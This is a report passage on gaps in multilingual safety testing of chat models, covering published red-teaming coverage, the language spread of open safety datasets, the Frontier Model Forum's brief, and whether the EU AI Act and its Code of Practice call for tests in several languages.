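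In 2025, Yong and colleagues checked the published reports for 24 leading chat models. Twenty of the models supported many languages, but only five reports described both safety training and red teaming in several languages. The report for Llama 3 gave red-teaming results in eight languages, six of them high-resource. Developers may test more than they publish, but customers and regulators cannot judge unpublished tests.

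A shortage of public tests makes uneven gains harder to detect before release. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024.

| Languages | Datasets |
|---|---|
| English only | 113 (78.5%) |
| Chinese only | 10 |
| Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean or French only | 5 (one each) |
| English and at least one other language | 16 |

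One dataset covers 106 languages, but its prompts are machine translations from English. The other 143 datasets together cover 31 languages. Since 2024, researchers have released new datasets in Korean and in Albanian and other European languages, so the share of datasets that are only in English may have fallen.

More public datasets would not be enough if developers didn't use them. Röttger and colleagues also looked at 29 leading models from 2024 and found that the developers of 13 had reported no safety results at release. For 11 of the other 16, the results relied at least partly on private test data, so outsiders cannot rerun those tests on the next version.

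The Frontier Model Forum's brief shows that the industry accepts much of the design described here. It tells developers to validate judge models separately in each language, to use prompts written by native speakers, and to report results by language, dialect and type of harm instead of as a single score. It estimates that most multilingual safety tests cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. AILuminate, a widely used industry benchmark, covers English, French and Chinese, with five more languages planned.

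But the brief is advice, and it covers only cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It sets no sample sizes or release limits and does not discuss comparing one version with the next, so a developer could follow all of it and still miss an uneven gain. The brief mentions the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments of February 2026, which recognise the need for evaluations in under-represented languages.

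### Does EU law require tests in several languages?

The European Union's AI Act does not specify which languages developers must test. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, Article 55(1) requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them to identify and reduce systemic risks. One way to comply is to follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and regulators presume that a company that follows it is complying with the Act. According to the European Commission, the Code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

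The best argument that the Code calls for multilingual tests relies on a general principle in the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), where signatories recognise that they will often have to adopt at least the state of the art when they assess and reduce systemic risks. A regulator could argue that English-only tests no longer meet that standard, since the developers' own industry body recommends testing in other languages. The argument is strongest for weapons and cyberattacks, which both the brief and the Code cover. It would be harder to make for everyday harms, such as bad advice about self-harm in Swahili.

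According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce these rules from 2 August 2026 by demanding information, gaining access to models or ordering a recall. The information it demands could include a company's unsafe response rates by language, for both the old and new versions of a model.
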